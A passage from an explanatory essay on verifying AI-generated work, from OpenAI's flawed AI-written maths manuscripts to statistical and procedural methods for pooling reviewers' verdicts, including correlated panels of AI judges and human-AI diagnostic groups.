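Mathematics should be the easiest place to put checked parts back together, because a proof is correct if all its steps are, and a computer can check the steps. A test of this came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with purported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased AI model had produced the results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

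OpenAI accompanied many of the manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a formal language for checking proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had one. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notes on the rest: "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A specialist who checked either of those two but took the construction as given could have found every other step correct. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to fix proofs, statements,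 hypotheses and citations. OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts for those, and some can't. A senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

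Even when a Lean proof passes, somebody has to check that it proves what the paper claims. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, a reader who took the Lean check as verification of the written argument would have been mistaken.

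A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. In December OpenAI added six papers to the collection with a claimed counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the Lean proof covers only the central claim, that the conjecture is false, and takes a different route from the papers. Human readers must still check the papers' other claims, such as that there are infinitely many distinct counterexamples of this kind.

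A valid proof may also prove the wrong theorem. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. The same blog's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* notes that the physicists who assessed the main result mostly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in ordinary language. That check is necessary, but somebody also has to compare the claims with the official description to see whether they answer the prize question.

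Proof checking does not detect missing credit either. Experts who read an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

The hospital can divide its own work in a similar way. A program can take over the well-defined tasks in the report, such as recomputing confidence intervals. The statistician is then free to check that each number is the one the recommendation needs and that it applies to patients of the right age.

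## Pool independent verdicts

Some claims are hard for even the right specialist to judge. Geriatricians might disagree about whether results from patients aged 62 apply to patients aged 79, and the hospital can't tell in advance which of them is right. But it can ask several geriatricians separately and pool their verdicts.

Pooling verdicts works only when every reviewer can judge the claim. If the hospital's four reviewers voted on the adjustment for kidney function, three of them would be guessing, and they could outvote the statistician.

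### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter. His theorem applies to a choice between two answers, one of them correct, under two conditions. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, greater than one half (competence), and one voter being right must not change the chance that another is (independence). Under these conditions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, if both have an odd number of members, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

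Suppose five independent geriatricians are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five geriatricians give independent verdicts and each is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict will be right 84% of the time. With nine geriatricians, it will be right 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of five will be right 32% of the time, and that of nine only 27%.

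Keeping the geriatricians apart does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes are correlated whenever they have a common cause, even if no voter influences another. Five geriatricians may all have read the same misleading trial, learned the same concepts and methods in training, or worked in the same noisy room.

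Dietrich (2008) argues that Condorcet's two conditions are never justified together. Suppose three-quarters of the claims are straightforward and the evidence on the rest is misleading. Each geriatrician judges 80% of the straightforward claims correctly and 40% of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, not 84%. A majority of nine would be right 80% of the time. Much larger groups would do worse, falling towards 75%, because they would get nearly every straightforward claim right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

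These geriatricians are competent over all claims combined, but their verdicts are not independent. If the claims are separated by type, the verdicts are independent within each type, but the geriatricians are not competent on the misleading claims. The hospital usually can't tell which type a given claim is.

### Averaging and shared bias

The hospital can average estimates in the same way as it counts votes. Suppose the drug really prevents 10 hospital admissions a year for every 1,000 patients. Reviewers who trust the blood marker give estimates that average 14, with a standard deviation of 6. If their estimates are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

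mean squared error = bias² + (standard deviation)²/n

For one reviewer this is 16 + 36 = 52, and for nine it is 16 + 4 = 20. It never falls below 16, the squared bias, however many reviewers the hospital adds.

Adding reviewers could even make the hospital more confident in a wrong estimate. The standard error is 2 for the average of nine estimates and 1 for the average of 36. With 36 reviewers, the average would probably lie between 12 and 16, and the true value of 10 would look almost impossible.

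### How many reviewers a correlated group is worth

Reviewers who share a belief have the same bias on a single question, so their errors are correlated over many questions. The hospital can measure this correlation, r.

If each of n reviewers has errors with variance s², the variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Each covariance is rs², so the total is

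s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Independent reviewers would have the same variance if there were

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers count as | 5 count as | 10 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
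| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

A more diverse group can therefore be better than a more expert one. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites a 1978 result by Hogarth that the accuracy of an average depends on both the reviewers' expertise and the correlation between their errors. For example, if ten reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 8, their average has a variance of 6.4. If ten better reviewers make errors with a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.3, their average has a variance of 13.3. When the hospital looks for a fifth geriatrician, it might prefer one who trained in another country to a close colleague of the first four.

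### How many flags should count

The hospital also has to decide how many reviewers must object before it acts. The experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and flagged 10% of correct ratings. The table shows how different rules would perform if reviewers had these rates and judged independently.

| Reviewers and rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
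|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 44% | 10% |
| Three, any flag counts | 82% | 27% |
| Three, two must flag | 41% | 3% |
| Three, all must flag | 9% | 0.1% |
| Nine, three must flag | 84% | 5% |
| Nine, five must flag | 36% | 0.1% |

If one reviewer's flag is enough, three reviewers miss an error only when all three miss it, which happens 18% of the time (0.56³). Under a majority rule, three reviewers catch slightly fewer errors than one reviewer, and nine catch fewer still.

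This is compatible with Condorcet's theorem, because the theorem uses a single accuracy figure for each voter. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows what changes when voters can make two kinds of error at different rates. In a large group of reviewers like these, about 44% will flag a wrong answer and about 10% will flag a correct one. A threshold between those two shares separates wrong answers from correct ones more reliably as the group grows. A majority rule sets the threshold at 50%, above both shares, so a very large group would pass almost every answer.

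With the right threshold, the hospital can even use reviewers who are wrong more often than they are right. If 90 of every 100 answers were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would be right 49% of the time, and Condorcet's theorem would suggest that pooling verdicts lowers accuracy. But nine such reviewers would be right about 85% of the time if the hospital acted when at least three of them flagged an answer.

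The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and the hospital has three reviewers. Acting on any flag, instead of requiring two, would catch about 8 more errors per 100 answers and raise about 19 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a false alarm takes an hour of the statistician's time and a missed error could harm patients.

The hospital can use the number of flags to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong, rather than reducing them to a yes or no. With these rates, each flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.44/0.10, or 4.4, and each pass multiplies them by 0.56/0.90, or about 0.62. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the probability of an error is 6% if none of the three reviewers flags the answer, 30% if one does, 75% if two do and 96% if all three do. The hospital could then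 investigate the most doubtful claims first.

All these figures assume that reviewers miss different errors. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 78% of them, while the other half are so well hidden that reviewers flag them only 10% of the time, as often as they flag correct answers. Each reviewer still catches 44% of errors on average, but additional reviewers mostly find the same obvious ones. Three reviewers then catch 63% of errors if any flag counts, down from 82%, and nine reviewers with a threshold of three catch 53%, down from 84%.

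### Weight verdicts by confidence

A simple vote gives a reviewer who is certain no more influence than one who is almost guessing. Suppose five people check a page for errors. Four skim it and put the chance of an error at 40%, but the fifth notices a wrong dose and puts it at 95%. A majority vote passes the page, but the average estimate is 51%, just enough to flag it.

UC Santa Barbara reports on research by Juni and Eckstein into searches such as looking for a crashed plane at sea or a tumour in a large set of images. Majority voting fails when only a few observers look directly at the target. Averaging everyone's confidence can work if those few are very sure of what they saw.

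But confident people also have to be right more often than hesitant ones. UK AISI suggests a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues as a model for pooling people's ratings of AI outputs. In it, pairs of people looked for a faint target and could tell each other how sure they were. Pairs with similar eyesight did better than either person alone, but when one person saw much less well than the other, the pair could do worse than its better member.

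*Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (2024) found that the most common diagnosis among several general practitioners was substantially more accurate than the average practitioner's. Choosing diagnoses by confidence improved accuracy only slightly, and choosing them by seniority reduced it. The hospital should be wary of letting its most senior geriatrician cast the deciding vote.

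### Weight verdicts by track record

If the hospital knows how often each reviewer has been right, it can calculate the weights. Suppose both answers seem equally likely at first and the reviewers are independent. A verdict from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A verdict from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five such reviewers who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6, and six by about 11.4, so it takes six to outvote the better reviewer.

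Adding is easier than multiplying, so analysts usually take logarithms and give each reviewer with accuracy p a weight of

w = log(p/(1 − p))

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

Often nobody knows the right answers to past questions. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates reviewers' error rates from their verdicts alone, provided that several reviewers have judged the same large set of questions:

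1. Take the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of error, judged against the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The hospital's single report may contain too few claims for this, but the hospital could use verdicts on earlier reports. More seriously, the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If four reviewers share the false belief about the blood marker and a fifth does not, the fifth will seem to make many errors, so the method will give the only correct reviewer less weight.

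### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can rescue a knowledgeable minority without any record of past performance. It works as follows:

1. Ask each person for their own answer.
2. Ask each person to predict what percentage of the group will give each answer.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

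A standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to PsyPost, almost everyone, including the people who knew better, expected others to say yes. The share who said yes was much lower than predicted, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

The hospital could ask 20 doctors whether a fall in the blood marker means that patients on the new drug will live longer. Suppose 13 say yes and 7 say no. Those who say yes predict on average that 85% of the group will agree with them. Those who say no know that theirs is a minority view, and predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is

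0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%

Only 65% said yes. "No" received 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 18.5%, so the rule selects "no" even though it lost the vote.

To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of doctors would say yes if the marker predicted survival, and 65% would still say yes if it did not. A doctor who isn't sure whether it does will predict that somewhere between 65% and 90% of doctors say yes. If the marker does not predict survival, the real figure is 65%, below the average prediction. If it does, the real figure is 90%, above the average prediction. Either way, the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than the doctors predicted on average.

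Weighting votes by confidence would not necessarily have corrected the majority's mistake, since people who wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital may be just as sure as those who know it is not. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. For example, if a majority vote got 30 questions in 100 wrong, the rule would get about 24 wrong.

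The rule fails when nobody in the group knows better. If all 20 doctors trust the blood marker, there is no better-informed minority to find. The rule can also choose a wrong answer because it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 3 of the 20 doctors (15%) hold a mistaken view that their colleagues have barely heard of. If the doctors predict, on average, that 5% of the group holds it, the rule would choose that view.

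People may also base their predictions on their own opinions, as Nature Asia mentions for contested topics such as politics. If everyone in the example predicted that 95% of the group would agree with them, the average prediction for "yes" would be 63.5%, just below the actual 65%. The rule would therefore choose "yes", as the majority did.

The hospital's small group is another limitation. The experiments used groups of 20 to 50 people, according to Nature Asia. With five geriatricians, one changed vote moves the result by 20 percentage points.

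### Evidence from pooled medical diagnoses

Medicine offers good tests of pooling because researchers can often find out later which diagnosis was right. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms (breast X-rays) by 101 radiologists in the United States. The radiologists had worked separately, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. The researchers drew random groups of radiologists and calculated what each group would have decided under different rules for combining the readings.

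Individual radiologists caught 76.2% of cancers on average and raised false alarms on 33.6% of mammograms without cancer. Depending on how many members had to agree, a group of five could either catch 86.1% of cancers with about the same false alarm rate as one radiologist, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as one radiologist. Groups also did better than their own best member. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists, and weighting each radiologist's verdict by their track record added only a little.

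A majority vote of five radiologists with these average rates would do better still if their errors were independent, catching 91% of cancers with 21% false alarms. Real groups probably fall short of this partly because some mammograms mislead most radiologists. Wolf and colleagues also needed mammograms with known outcomes to set the thresholds, and the hospital would need them to set thresholds for its own reviewers.

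Pooling does not always beat the best doctor. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) found that in breast and skin cancer detection, a key factor in whether it does is whether the doctors are similarly accurate. For example, if three independent doctors are right 75%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right about 81% of the time, which is better than any of them. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, and the hospital would do better to rely on the best doctor alone. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, recommends taking accuracy into account when assembling groups.

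Several less specialised people can sometimes replace one specialist. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. But the non-specialists were medically trained, so the result does not suggest that the hospital could replace its statistician with several lawyers.

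Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added AI models to the groups. They took 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. Physicians and models could give ranked lists. The first diagnosis on a list scored 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and each score was multiplied by a weight based on how accurate its source had been on other cases. If a physician listed heart failure and then pneumonia, a model listed pneumonia and then asthma, and both had a weight of 1, pneumonia would win with 1.5 points.

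Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, yet adding one physician improved every model's results. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time, and groups of five did so 55% to 65% of the time.

When a physician and a model were both wrong, they rarely put the same wrong diagnosis first, so wrong votes were scattered across many conditions while votes for the right one accumulated. Pooling helps less with yes-or-no questions, because everybody who is wrong gives the same answer. The hospital may learn more by asking its geriatricians "How many admissions would the drug prevent at 79?" than "Does it work at 79?"

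Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper bound for real practice, because editors chose the cases partly for their educational value. The models also date from early 2024 or before. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for physicians to correct, so the gain from adding a physician may now be smaller.

### AI systems as extra reviewers

The hospital could get nine more verdicts in minutes by asking nine AI systems, but those verdicts might add little independent evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. Kohli also had the models choose the better of two AI responses.

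*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges on similar choices between responses. The judges were five small open models, each used with two styles of instruction. The paper also tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | AI reviewers | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
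|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, pairs of responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On the pairs of sentences, the majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Ten human answers had an effective number of 5.8 on these pairs. But the correct answer was whatever most people chose, so whenever the models consistently disagreed with people, it counted as a shared error by the models.

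A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The hospital would need questions with known answers to find out which model is best. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel of 21 judges was more accurate than any single judge.

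Better weighting did not solve the problem in Kohli's tests. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on the pairs of sentences, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, about a tenth of the gain that independent models would have achieved.

Using models from different companies does not ensure independence. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But in Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

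Mixing strong and weak models helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel was not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

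Correlated votes can also mislead someone who compares two AI systems. If ten judges each compare the systems' answers to 100 questions, counting their verdicts as 1,000 separate observations overstates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this made a difference between two sets of answers look statistically significant when it was not significant in a test that counted each question once.

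An AI panel's disagreements may be more useful than its votes. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. These figures imply that flagging every disagreement would have caught about 90% of the majority's wrong answers, but would also have flagged about 60% of its correct ones.

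The hospital could use such a panel to decide which claims its specialists should examine first. It should not skip a claim just because all nine models accept it, since they may all be wrong about the blood marker in the same way.

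## Decide whether reviewers should discuss the answer

A vote combines reviewers' conclusions but not the facts behind them. The hospital could count or weight its reviewers' approvals in any way and still not discover that two papers in the AI system's report describe the same 800 patients. The reviewers will find that error only if the pharmacologist, who has read one paper, compares notes with the statistician, who has read the other. The pharmacologist might mention that the trial recruited at nine Danish hospitals, and the statistician might reply that the one in the other paper did too.

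Discussion also lets one reviewer show the others an error. The statistician has only one of the four votes on the kidney adjustment, but in a meeting they can explain why the adjustment hides the harm. The lawyer may follow that explanation even though they could not have worked it out alone. However, discussion can also persuade reviewers to accept a mistake or drop a sound objection.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

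*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each sees more evidence of guilt than of innocence and votes to convict, so the group convicts even when votes are weighted by confidence. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones, and might acquit.

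In what psychologists call a hidden profile, all the facts together favour one option, but each person's share favours another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups discover the better option by talking. They had 228 students read about three invented candidates for student body president and choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each.

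In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and no two members read about the same strengths. In some of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to every member. In the rest, B looked best to two members and C to the other two. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

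| | All facts shared | Facts divided, B looks best | Facts divided, B or C looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Students who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

Only 7 of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, although their members had between them all the facts that led most of the other groups to choose A. All seven happened to include at least two members who preferred A from the start. Across the experiment, when three or four members began with the same favourite, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. Most groups could have reached the same decision by voting without discussion.

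Stasser and Titus explain this by how likely each fact is to be mentioned. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact only one person knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support their current favourite. After discussion, students in groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, and most of these students had already read about those strengths.

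Later experiments repeated the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had them all. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everybody knew, so the hospital can't expect to solve the problem by inviting more people to the meeting.

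Researchers design these tasks so that nearly everyone starts out wrong. Many real decisions are easier, but the double-counted trial has the same structure, because each reviewer's own paper gives them a reason to approve.

### Getting the facts into the open

The quality of a group's decision depends on which facts the group discusses. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

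Before a meeting, the hospital could ask each reviewer to list facts that the others probably don't know, such as where and when each trial recruited. The group would then go through the lists before anyone announced a verdict. Written lists also help when people have too much information to remember. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, cites earlier research that identifies this as a cause of failure.

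*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Discussion may therefore work better for a question that has such an answer, like "Do any of these papers describe the same patients?", than for one that doesn't, like "Is the evidence strong?"

Disagreement before the meeting may also help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates and found that groups whose members had disagreed beforehand decided better. Stasser and Titus expected the same result in the groups split between B and C. They didn't find it, but they had only 17 such groups. If all four reviewers favour the drug before they meet, the hospital has some reason to invite a colleague who genuinely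 doubts it.

Reviewers may miss an error even after they share all their facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that confirmation bias also affects how individual members judge the facts they hear. A pharmacologist who likes the drug may hear about the Danish hospitals and decide the overlap is unimportant. Someone should recalculate the result without the duplicate patients, so that the group needn't rely on anyone's impression of how much the overlap matters.

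### Problems where one person can show the answer

Groups do far better when members can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. In the Wason selection task, for example, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4, but no letter behind the 4 could break the rule, whereas a vowel behind the 7 would.

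David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved this task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If five independent people each had a 9% chance of being right, their majority would be right less than 1% of the time. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone, about 40% of groups this size would solve the task. The real groups did better, so members probably worked out the answer together as well as passing it to each other.

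The kidney adjustment resembles this problem if the statistician can explain it clearly. So does the wrong dose, because anyone can open the trial paper and point to "5 mg". The blood marker is different, because a lone doubter has nothing to show the others without a trial that counted deaths.

### Estimates that converge without improving

For many claims, reviewers can offer only their judgement. In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's estimates affects such judgements. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime statistics. Each student answered every question five times, and only some saw other people's estimates between attempts. Seeing the estimates made people's answers more alike and made people more confident, but it did not reliably make the group more accurate.

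In the hospital example, suppose the drug prevents 10 admissions a year for every 1,000 patients, and the four reviewers first estimate 6, 12, 16 and 22. After seeing one another's figures, they revise these to 12, 13, 15 and 16. The reviewers' average error falls from 6 to 4, but the average of their estimates is still 14, so the group's answer is no more accurate. The range of estimates has also narrowed so much that it no longer includes the true value. A manager who saw only the second set would think the reviewers knew the answer precisely.

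In a more hopeful 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers. UK AISI cites this experiment as evidence that discussion can have an outsized effect on collective accuracy.

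The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Lorenz's students saw numbers without reasons, so they couldn't tell a well-informed estimate from a guess. Navajas's participants could explain how they had reached their estimates. They also worked in separate groups of five, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others and averaging could offset it. But the experiments also used different questions and participants, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports a similar gain when small groups of language models agreed on ratings of papers.

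If the hospital could recruit 12 geriatricians, these results suggest that averaging the answers of three separate groups of four would work better than holding one meeting of 12. With only four geriatricians, it would have just one group's answer and could not average across groups.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early application in 1962 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The hospital could use it to estimate how many admissions the drug would prevent among patients aged 79:

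1. An organiser sends the same precisely worded question to five geriatricians, who don't learn who gave which answer.
2. Each returns an estimate with reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the reasons, without names.
4. Each geriatrician revises their estimate or explains why they are keeping it.
5. The organiser repeats steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing much, and then takes the median, the middle estimate.

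Suppose the first estimates are 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a median of 8. The geriatrician who answered 2 explains that the trials excluded people with advanced kidney disease, who make up a third of the hospital's patients. In the second round the estimates are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the median falls to 5. The first-round median would have been 8 whether the geriatrician had guessed carelessly or knew something important.

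Anonymity makes it easier for reviewers to contradict a senior colleague and to change their minds. But if the organiser passes on only the numbers, the procedure resembles Lorenz's experiment, and agreement at the end is poor evidence of accuracy.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials of the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the trials used students and gave them little feedback beyond the numbers, so they may not show what specialists could achieve by exchanging full reasons.

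Bowkis and colleagues expect such processes to help AI safety research but not to be enough. The blood marker is a case where they could fall short, since five geriatricians who all trust it could go through ten rounds without anyone giving a reason to doubt it. The method is also better suited to making estimates than to finding combination errors, because nobody would think to list a trial's recruitment sites among their reasons for an estimate.

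*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used a looser version of the method. Three people rated the demands that test questions place on AI systems. They then met to discuss every question in their sample on which the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points, until they agreed. Some disagreements arose because raters had misread words or lacked knowledge. In other cases, raters could no longer explain their ratings, possibly because they had been tired when they gave them. Discussion is an easy way to correct such mistakes. But the raters were not anonymous, as they would have been in the original method, and they did not discuss questions on which all three had made the same mistake.

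### Groups that discussed AI outputs

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, tested whether discussion helps people recognise AI-written text. They hired 49 freelancers to read 14 three-paragraph news articles and pick the one paragraph in each that a language model had written. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The freelancers first worked alone, then discussed the same articles by online chat in groups of two or three. Each member could submit their own answer whether or not the group agreed.

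Half the groups also had a chatbot that asked questions to encourage reasoning, without suggesting answers.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without the chatbot | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Groups with the chatbot | 48.9% | 57.4% |

Accuracy rose by about nine percentage points in both cases. The chatbot made participation more even and drew out more reasoning, but the small difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The hospital shouldn't take a lively, balanced meeting as a sign that the group has found the errors.

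Some of the gain may have come from seeing each article a second time. No group reread the articles without discussing them, so the study can't separate that effect from the effect of discussion. The models were also old (GPT-2 and GPT-3.5), and recognising who wrote a paragraph is different from judging whether it is right.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, used a task closer to the hospital's. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. They made its first nine answers correct to build trust. Every student first recorded a private answer and their confidence in it. Then 22 students worked alone with the AI's advice, and the others worked in six teams of four. Some teams talked for a minute before seeing the advice, while others saw it first and then had two minutes to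 talk.

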